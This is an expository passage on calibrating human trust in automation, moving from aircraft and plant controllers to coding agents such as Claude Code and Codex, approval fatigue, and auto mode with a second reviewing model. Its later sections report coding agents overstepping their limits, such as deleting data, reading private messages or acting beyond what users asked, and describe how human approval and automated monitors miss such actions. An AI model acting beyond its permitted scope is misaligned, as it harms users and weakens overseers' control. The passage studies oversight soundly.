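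Inagaki's own analysis concerns an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1 and continue if it is above, but has only one or two seconds to recognize the failure, decide and act. The alarm may be false, and the pilot may misread it or hesitate. Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each way of deciding, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

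A clearer display can reduce the need to transfer authority from the pilot. Cockpits typically give the message "Engine failure", which the pilot has to interpret because it means stopping the takeoff if it comes before V1 and continuing if it comes after. Inagaki's model implies that pilots would need a display showing "Go" or "Abort" if they were to keep the decision at all times. But in an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with a transfer of authority.

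Moray, Inagaki and Itoh extended adaptive automation to process control in 2000. In plants, too, the best arrangement depends on what the designer wants to minimize. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear reactor. The procedure finished soonest, on average, when the automation gave the operator a limited time to veto each action. The operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted first and reported afterward.

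Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) point out in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that people may not accept automation that can overrule them, however well it works. Operators may also fail to realize what the automation is doing. Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot accidentally put the aircraft into the mode for abandoning a landing, then kept trying to land. The autopilot countered each push towards the ground with a stronger command to climb. After any automatic change, the operator must be able to see which mode is active and how to leave it.

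One compromise is to have the system change modes by default and let the operator override it when they have time. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* reports that this improved performance in controlling a simulated robotic arm. Supervisors can use the log of overrides to identify operators who reverse every change to automatic within seconds. These operators get almost no new evidence about automatic control, and supervisors should find out why they keep overriding it.

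### Adjusting the display to the operator's trust

A system can change how much it shows the operator instead of changing the mode. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tested this with an online game in which people searched buildings for gunmen. A robot looked inside first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

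The simplest display gave the robot's finding and its recommendation. A fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the fullest also included seven thermal images. Akash and colleagues fitted a model to data from 196 people. The model estimates whether a person's trust is high or low from whether they follow the advice, and their workload from how long they take to respond. The system then chooses the display that should give the best mix of correct and quick decisions.

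In tests with 197 other participants, decisions were better with the adaptive displays than with the simplest display, and quicker than with the fullest. The adaptive displays did not beat the fullest display on correctness or the simplest on speed, so they gave designers a way to trade correctness against speed.

The game also shows why raising trust can worsen calibration. The table gives the expected seconds per building, calculated from the game's rules, for someone who sees only the recommendation.

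| Robot recommends | In light armour | In heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 | 7 |
| Heavy armour | 17 | 7 |

Heavy armour is the better choice whatever the robot recommends. Always following the robot takes an average of 8 seconds per building, while always wearing heavy armour takes 7. A recommendation of light armour would be worth following only if it were right more than 80% of the time. A display that only persuaded people to trust this robot would therefore slow them down. The thermal images could help, because a person who read them perfectly would need an average of only 5 seconds per building, plus the time spent looking. In most situations, the fullest display was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, which Akash and colleagues regard as better calibration.

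Their method would work poorly for an operator stuck in manual, because it treats each refusal as a sign of low trust. It can't distinguish someone who lacks evidence about the automation from someone who has correctly decided that it isn't good enough. In the game, a person who sensibly wore heavy armour every time would seem distrustful whenever the robot recommended light armour.

A supervisor can judge any of these remedies by asking how it would affect the operator's trust if the controller were still faulty. An accurate replay or a trial on representative work would lower that trust, as it should, but encouragement or a notice based on an untested repair would still raise it.

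### One operator after a repair

Suppose a faulty flow sensor makes a pump controller erratic for a week, so the operator switches to manual. A technician replaces the sensor, but a month later the operator is still running the pump by hand. The figures below are invented.

For each batch, the supervisor first logs which mode the operator used, who or what started any change of mode, how busy the plant was and whether the batch met its target. The log should also include the dates and sizes of faults, details of the repair, and how long the controller takes to engage. Once a week, the operator estimates how many batches in ten would succeed in each mode.

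The operator has met the target by hand on 70 of the last 100 batches. On other shifts with similar work, the repaired controller has met it on 41 of 50, or 82%. The difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so the controller is probably better, but its advantage could be close to zero. This evidence justifies trying remedies that take little effort, but not ordering the operator to switch.

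The supervisor should first try a notice that names the sensor, describes the repair and gives the results from the other shifts. If the operator's estimate for the controller rises to eight in ten and they start using it, nothing more is needed. If the estimate rises but they stay in manual, the supervisor should ask how long the controller takes to engage and who gets blamed when a batch fails. If the estimate doesn't rise, the operator may doubt that the other shifts are comparable. A simulated replay of their own recent batches would answer that doubt, provided the simulation can reproduce what happened under manual control.

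If the operator still isn't convinced, the next step is a trial of 20 ordinary batches, including busy periods, with the operator watching. The controller passes if it meets the target on at least 15, a threshold agreed beforehand. A controller with a true success rate of 82% would pass 86% of such trials, while one with a rate of 60% would pass only 13%. The trial should end at the sixth failure, when the controller can no longer pass, or immediately if a failure threatens people or equipment.

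If the controller fails the trial, the operator returns to manual and the technician inspects the controller again. If it passes, the operator chooses freely again. An operator who has seen it pass and estimates both success rates accurately but still prefers manual has enough evidence, so the supervisor should stop offering more. The plant's managers can still decide that the extra output justifies requiring automatic control.

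If the operator moves to automatic, the reminders can stop but the log should continue. If the controller starts to fail again, an operator whose trust is well calibrated will notice and return to manual. If the operator stays in automatic through a run of visible failures, the intervention has raised their trust without improving its calibration.

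## Choosing between approving an AI agent's steps and letting it run

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to edit files and run commands until it has carried out a request, such as fixing a bug. Its user can make it ask for approval before each action, or let it proceed and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Like the dairy operator with the pump, the user makes this choice repeatedly, and each mode gives them different evidence.

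Approving an agent's steps differs from running a plant in manual, though. A plant operator in manual does the controller's job, whereas the agent writes the code whether or not someone approves its steps. Working without the agent is closer to running the pump by hand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 agent users, and 59% said they worked without the agent when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves. Just over half did so to understand a problem deeply or to practise a skill.

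An operator who doubts the controller needs the self-confidence to run the pump, while a user who doubts the agent needs confidence in their own ability to recognize a bad command when it appears on the screen.

### What each mode shows the user

An approved command runs just as it would have without the approval prompt, so users can learn a lot about an agent without giving up control. After seeing 500 sensible requests, a user has good evidence about the next one of the same kind. An operator who runs a pump manually learns nothing comparable about its automatic controller, because the controller is idle. What a user can learn about an agent therefore depends only partly on the mode they choose.

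An approver still doesn't learn how well the agent would work alone for an hour, when one wrong assumption can spoil all the later steps. They also don't learn whether they would notice the mistake in time to interrupt.

Letting the agent run also hides some of what it does. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of their respondents logged or audited what agents did. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those surveyed, 73.9% checked the agent's changes by hand, but 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee could not tell what the main agent's helper agents were doing.

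Users learn little about their own skill as approvers in either mode. They may never find out that a command they refused was harmless, and they may not discover the damage from a harmful one they approved until much later.

Someone who approves each step because they distrust the agent is therefore less likely to get stuck than an operator who has switched off a controller, because they keep seeing evidence about the agent. They still have to learn from that evidence, and in the 2026 belief-updating experiment most ratings didn't change even when people saw every result.

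### Why approval and interruption can rise together

The largest study of this choice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

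People who trust the agent to run alone stop it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Without approval prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent partway through.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose that sessions in both modes have equally many turns, and that the rise came only from users moving to automatic approval. They would then have to interrupt in 1% of turns when approving each step and in 21% when not:

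new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A difference that large is hard to believe, because users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to missing prompts. The most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have been better at seeing when to step in, or may have given the agent harder work.

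People may interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky command.

Users also supervise an agent after it has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and pushed back in 45.7% by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The logs cover several companies' agents, but about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about the others.

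Anthropic takes the rising interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is reasonable, but a count of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated in other ways, and found none. These developers approved actions without close review more often and used no more safeguards than others. They may have been watching the output instead, as 57% of all respondents said they did.

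### Whether trust is reinforcing itself

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests that users' trust builds steadily. This could happen if each unattended session that went well made users more willing to run another, but several other things could produce the same rise.

One possible explanation for the increase is that users who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the agent. The figure for 750 sessions includes only people who got that far. Suppose a fifth of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If 40% of the first group reach 750 sessions but only 15% of the second do, the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

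The users who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The study counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day or more. People also differ in how much freedom they give an agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

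Skill may affect both who keeps using an agent and how much they let it do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. People who often abandon sessions seem more likely to stop using the product, though the two aren't the same.

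The work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of an average task rose by 27%. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, and harder tasks need more correction. Moving to harder work could therefore increase both automatic approval and interruptions, even if the user's trust stayed the same.

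Better models are another possible explanation, since a user's 750th session may use a newer model than their first. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent has improved, users may be right to give it more freedom. However, the longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic concludes that improved capability can't be the only cause.

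The default setting also matters. Claude Code required approval unless the user turned on automatic approval, so anyone who wanted it from the start had to find out how. If some people took longer than others, average use of automatic approval would rise slowly even though nobody's opinion had changed.

Finally, users may let the agent run because they are tired of being asked. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less after it had performed reliably, which is consistent with growing trust. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. A company that treats every approval as a sign of trust will overestimate how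 much its users trust the agent.

The autonomy study is therefore good evidence that experienced users supervise agents differently, but weak evidence that their trust is self-reinforcing. A better test would follow the same users and compare their next choices after good and bad unattended sessions, on similar tasks and with the same model.

### What high approval rates mean

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both articles attribute much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them.

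A high approval rate doesn't prove that a person is approving carelessly, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration of the reviewer's use inside OpenAI, the agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of them need review, and the reviewer approves 713. If most of those decisions are right, a very careful person would also approve almost every request.

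Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They can evidently reject proposals, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Tests with known dangers are more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and recorded whether they refused a dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

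Fatigue could explain that decline, but not why more than 80% of testers missed the danger near the start. Some may not have understood the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 31 of which involved prompts that gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a prompt might name a script without showing what it would do to the user's files. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so people may do better on real projects.

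An independent experiment also suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

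| How permission worked | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants. They faced far fewer prompts than the first group but approved slightly more of these actions (46% against 40%). They may have assumed that anything reaching them was reasonable, or they may have liked the extra help. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. For instance, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

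The rules didn't help much because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 they set. They still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The task took only a few minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone answering their thousandth prompt.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, using a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired, that asking the reviewer to approve more actions can make oversight less safe. This is plausible for long sessions, but designers who use fewer prompts should also make the remaining ones easier to understand.

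Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which is not reliably different. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after allowing for how much they used agents.

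Prompts can also lead people to stop approving steps manually. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. These users switched because approving was too much work, and they may trust the agent no more than before. People in Patton's experiments likewise used automation more when they felt overloaded.

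### The change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic operation the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen another setting might get a single prompt with the option to switch, and those with a pinned default kept it. On 22 October, the company announced that it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

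In auto mode, the new default, a second model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent returns to manual approval. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which works similarly, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

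Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the second model does better than a typical user. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found that serious harm the user hadn't asked for was more than twice as common under manual approval as in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison of real sessions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake does serious harm. The comparison also covered only flagged sessions, so the result may not hold for ordinary use.

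Whether auto mode is safer for someone depends on how carefully they would otherwise check. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. At 17%, a person would have to catch more than five in six such actions to do better. Few of the paid testers came close to that, but Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully.

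### What later users learn first

Someone who began using Claude Code in 2025 usually started by approving its actions. This was tedious, but it showed them which commands the agent tends to run and where it goes wrong. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Someone who starts in auto mode hasn't had this experience and judges the agent mainly by its results. Another interviewee found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone.

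New users may also give the agent credit for the second model's work. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, the second model refuses seven actions, but after four of those refusals the agent finds a safer route without stopping. The user therefore sees three interruptions instead of 720 requests for approval. If they later turn off the checks or move to an agent without them, they may trust the agent too much.

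The first time an agent makes a serious mistake, an approver can catch the bad command before it runs, whereas someone in auto mode may discover the damage afterwards. People lose less trust in automation when they catch its mistakes, so a failure that gets past the second model could discourage new users in auto mode more than it would have discouraged an approver. But they should meet fewer such failures if the second model works as well as Anthropic's tests suggest.

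The people who chose the new default had a different introduction to agents than beginners will now get. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed, also runs with automatic review. This is good evidence that skilled users can work this way, but it doesn't show what beginners will learn by doing so.

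A beginner who starts in auto mode can switch to manual approval with a keystroke. But few people will have a reason to try approving each step if nothing has visibly gone wrong, so they may never find out whether they would catch what the second model misses. The new default also makes the share of automatic sessions a poor measure of trust, because a user can now reach 100% without ever making a choice, and switching to manual approval is now more informative.

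Researchers could use the change to test whether the first weeks matter. People who signed up in July 2026 and kept the standard settings approved each step for several weeks before the switch, while those who signed up in late August had no such period. Both groups now start new sessions in auto mode. Researchers could compare how often each group interrupts the agent, returns to manual approval or turns off the checks after the same number of sessions. They would have to include the July users who changed their settings before the switch, or the groups would differ from the start. A new model could also skew the comparison if it were released after the July group's hundredth session but before the August group's. If the July group still supervises differently after several hundred sessions on similar work, the early weeks of approving steps probably had a lasting effect.
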